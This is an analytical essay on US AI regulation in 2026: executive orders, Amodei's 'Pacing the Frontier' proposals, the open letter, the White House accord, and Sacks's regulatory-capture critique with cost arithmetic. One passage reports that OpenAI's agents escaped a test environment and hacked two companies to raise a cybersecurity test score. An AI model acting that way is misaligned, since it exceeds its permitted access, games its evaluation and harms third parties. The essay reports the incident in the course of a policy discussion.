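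The administration had just issued its own, weaker measure, Executive Order 14409 of June 2. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the order set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licenses before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

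A voluntary system can work like a license if officials have other ways to punish a company that refuses. Mills also reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. That report comes from a minor outlet and needs confirmation. If it is right, the government used export law to restrict particular models months before BIS removed its unenforced general control on model weights.

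### A breach, a letter and a call to slow down

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training and that Altman later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Members of both parties soon introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

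A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later put the figure at 1,324. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among those who signed.

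OpenAI also endorsed the employees' effort as a company, though it was not yet asking for a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its statement, which said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and offered to help the government develop ways to do so.

Amodei did ask for one on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

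- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step was harder because, as Amodei noted, some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so AI companies that want to slow down together have a reason to involve the government. Each may also fear that a competitor will overtake it if it slows down alone.

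VandeHei and Allen write that Altman agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, supported the essay's general direction. This support shouldn't count as agreement on particular rules, because endorsing a general direction is much easier than accepting a legal limit on one's next model.

Six companies then signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says the White House was considering making the terms binding. But Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them,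 according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

### The November outline

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary, the risk assessments would be mandatory and the auditors would be independent. The government could block training as well as releases. Amodei argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

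The power over training is the most important addition to the June proposal. It would let officials intervene before a dangerous model exists, which a release test can't do. Developers could still start a training run without prior permission, so the power isn't a form of licensing. Amodei continued to reject a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days. The company also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. The difference between the two waits is a fair measure of how much longer a wait Anthropic will accept if its competitors have to do the same.

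OpenAI's own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published that day, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026) dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He notes that OpenAI refers to "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress.

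Downes is too harsh, because a required demonstration of safety would be a real limit on OpenAI if someone outside the company judged it. If a government agency judged it, OpenAI's position would again be close to Altman's 2023 proposal. The principle would add little to existing practice if OpenAI judged its own safeguards.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency | Against prior approval, in Altman's testimony | Safeguards shown before each capability threshold | Reversal in 2025, then a partial return |
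| Anthropic | Mandatory testing and auditing | Transparency laws | Mandatory testing and power to block training or release | Narrower, then broader than in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Licenses for the most capable models | No renewed call in its export post | Its AI chief calls regulation necessary | Change of emphasis |
| Google | Oversight by existing regulators | Testing by each company's home government | Hassabis backs pacing | Gradual move toward regulation |
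| Meta | No known call for licensing | Against controls on open models | Voluntary audits under the accord | Limited |

None of this was law by early December 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans but that Democrats might pass a bill after they take control of both houses of Congress in January. President Trump could veto it.

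### Would cloud providers help enforce the rules?

Amodei's June proposal assigns duties to developers, evaluators and the government but none to cloud providers or data center owners. The principles he named in November also focus on AI companies, and the embedded evaluators would work inside the developer's company. A bill based on these principles could still require cloud providers to report large training runs, as the 2024 proposal on clusters would effectively have done.

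Evaluators inside the developer can talk to staff and see code and training data that a cloud provider usually can't see. A cloud provider would also struggle to enforce the speed limit, because it can't easily tell whether engineers are using a new model to design its successor or to write billing software.

Cloud providers could also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic gets much of its compute from Google, which develops competing models. If Google had to decide whether an Anthropic training run was legal, Anthropic might reasonably worry about whether Google would decide fairly and how much it would learn about the run.

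Without cloud providers, the system depends on developers to identify themselves. A new company could rent 10,000 H100s and perform 10^25 operations in about twelve days at peak speed. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI would not know about it, but the company's cloud provider would at least have a billing record. A modest reporting requirement for cloud providers would fill that gap and leave the technical judgments to evaluators.

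Anthropic's November requests on computing hardware were aimed at China, while at home it wanted to regulate the companies that develop the models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supported three bills, including the Chip Security Act, in response to the worry that China would catch up.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules that they could afford and startups could not. He described audits and similar duties as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

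Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

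A rough calculation supports him on the number. At peak speed, an H100 would need

10^25 ÷ 990 trillion ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 million

hours to perform that many operations. If the chips sustain 40% of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The 10^26 threshold in Biden's order would correspond to about $140 million. A fixed audit cost of $1 million would add 7% to the cheaper run but only 0.1% to one that cost $1 billion.

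This mainly supports a higher threshold, or one that rises over time, and doesn't show that the largest developers should be exempt from testing. A business that trained a small custom model from scratch would usually stay far below even a threshold of 10^25 operations. The difficult case is a business that adapts a very large open model, because a badly written law might count the original training toward that business's total.

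VandeHei and Allen add the counterargument that small models can also be dangerous, especially those that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. That is a reason to worry about exempting small models, but it doesn't address Sacks's point about costs, because covering small models would put the same fixed costs on more small companies.

Amodei's better answer is that he did not ask for a federal law that would benefit large developers by overriding stricter state laws or protecting them from lawsuits. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he opposes broad limits on state laws and says that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. A House draft from June was friendlier to developers on state laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose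 catastrophic risks, but barred states from enforcing laws on AI model development for three years.

Sacks preferred to rely on product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This would spare startups the cost of an audit and punish only companies whose products cause harm. Amodei wanted both liability and regulation. His position is more convincing for the worst risks, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs far more than the company is worth, and a lawsuit comes only after the damage.

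### Which companies would gain

The audits and risk assessments in Amodei's plan would be hardest on a small developer just above the threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have large safety teams and could spread the cost over much higher sales. Outside evaluators would get more work.

The speed limit could have the opposite effect. A 90-day wait before using a new model would most hold back a company whose model is better at AI research than its competitors' models, and the others could use the time to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and argued against letting Amodei set its pace. That is a good reason to have a public body set the limits, though this particular limit would hurt the leading company most.

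Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This fits Sacks's suspicion that the plan would help the company, but it could also mean that investors did not expect such a law to pass.

A power to block releases would be hardest on companies that publish their model weights. If a problem appears, Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own service, but Meta can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore demand more evidence before allowing an open release. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting open models but said it had never advocated banning them. Even without a ban, Anthropic could benefit from rules that slow its open competitors.

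Cloud providers would have little paperwork under a system that left them out of enforcement, but they would lose some rental income if their customers trained fewer models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wanted to go much further than Amodei by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. That would cost cloud companies and chipmakers far more than Amodei's plan, because much of the demand for their newest hardware comes from the race to train better models.
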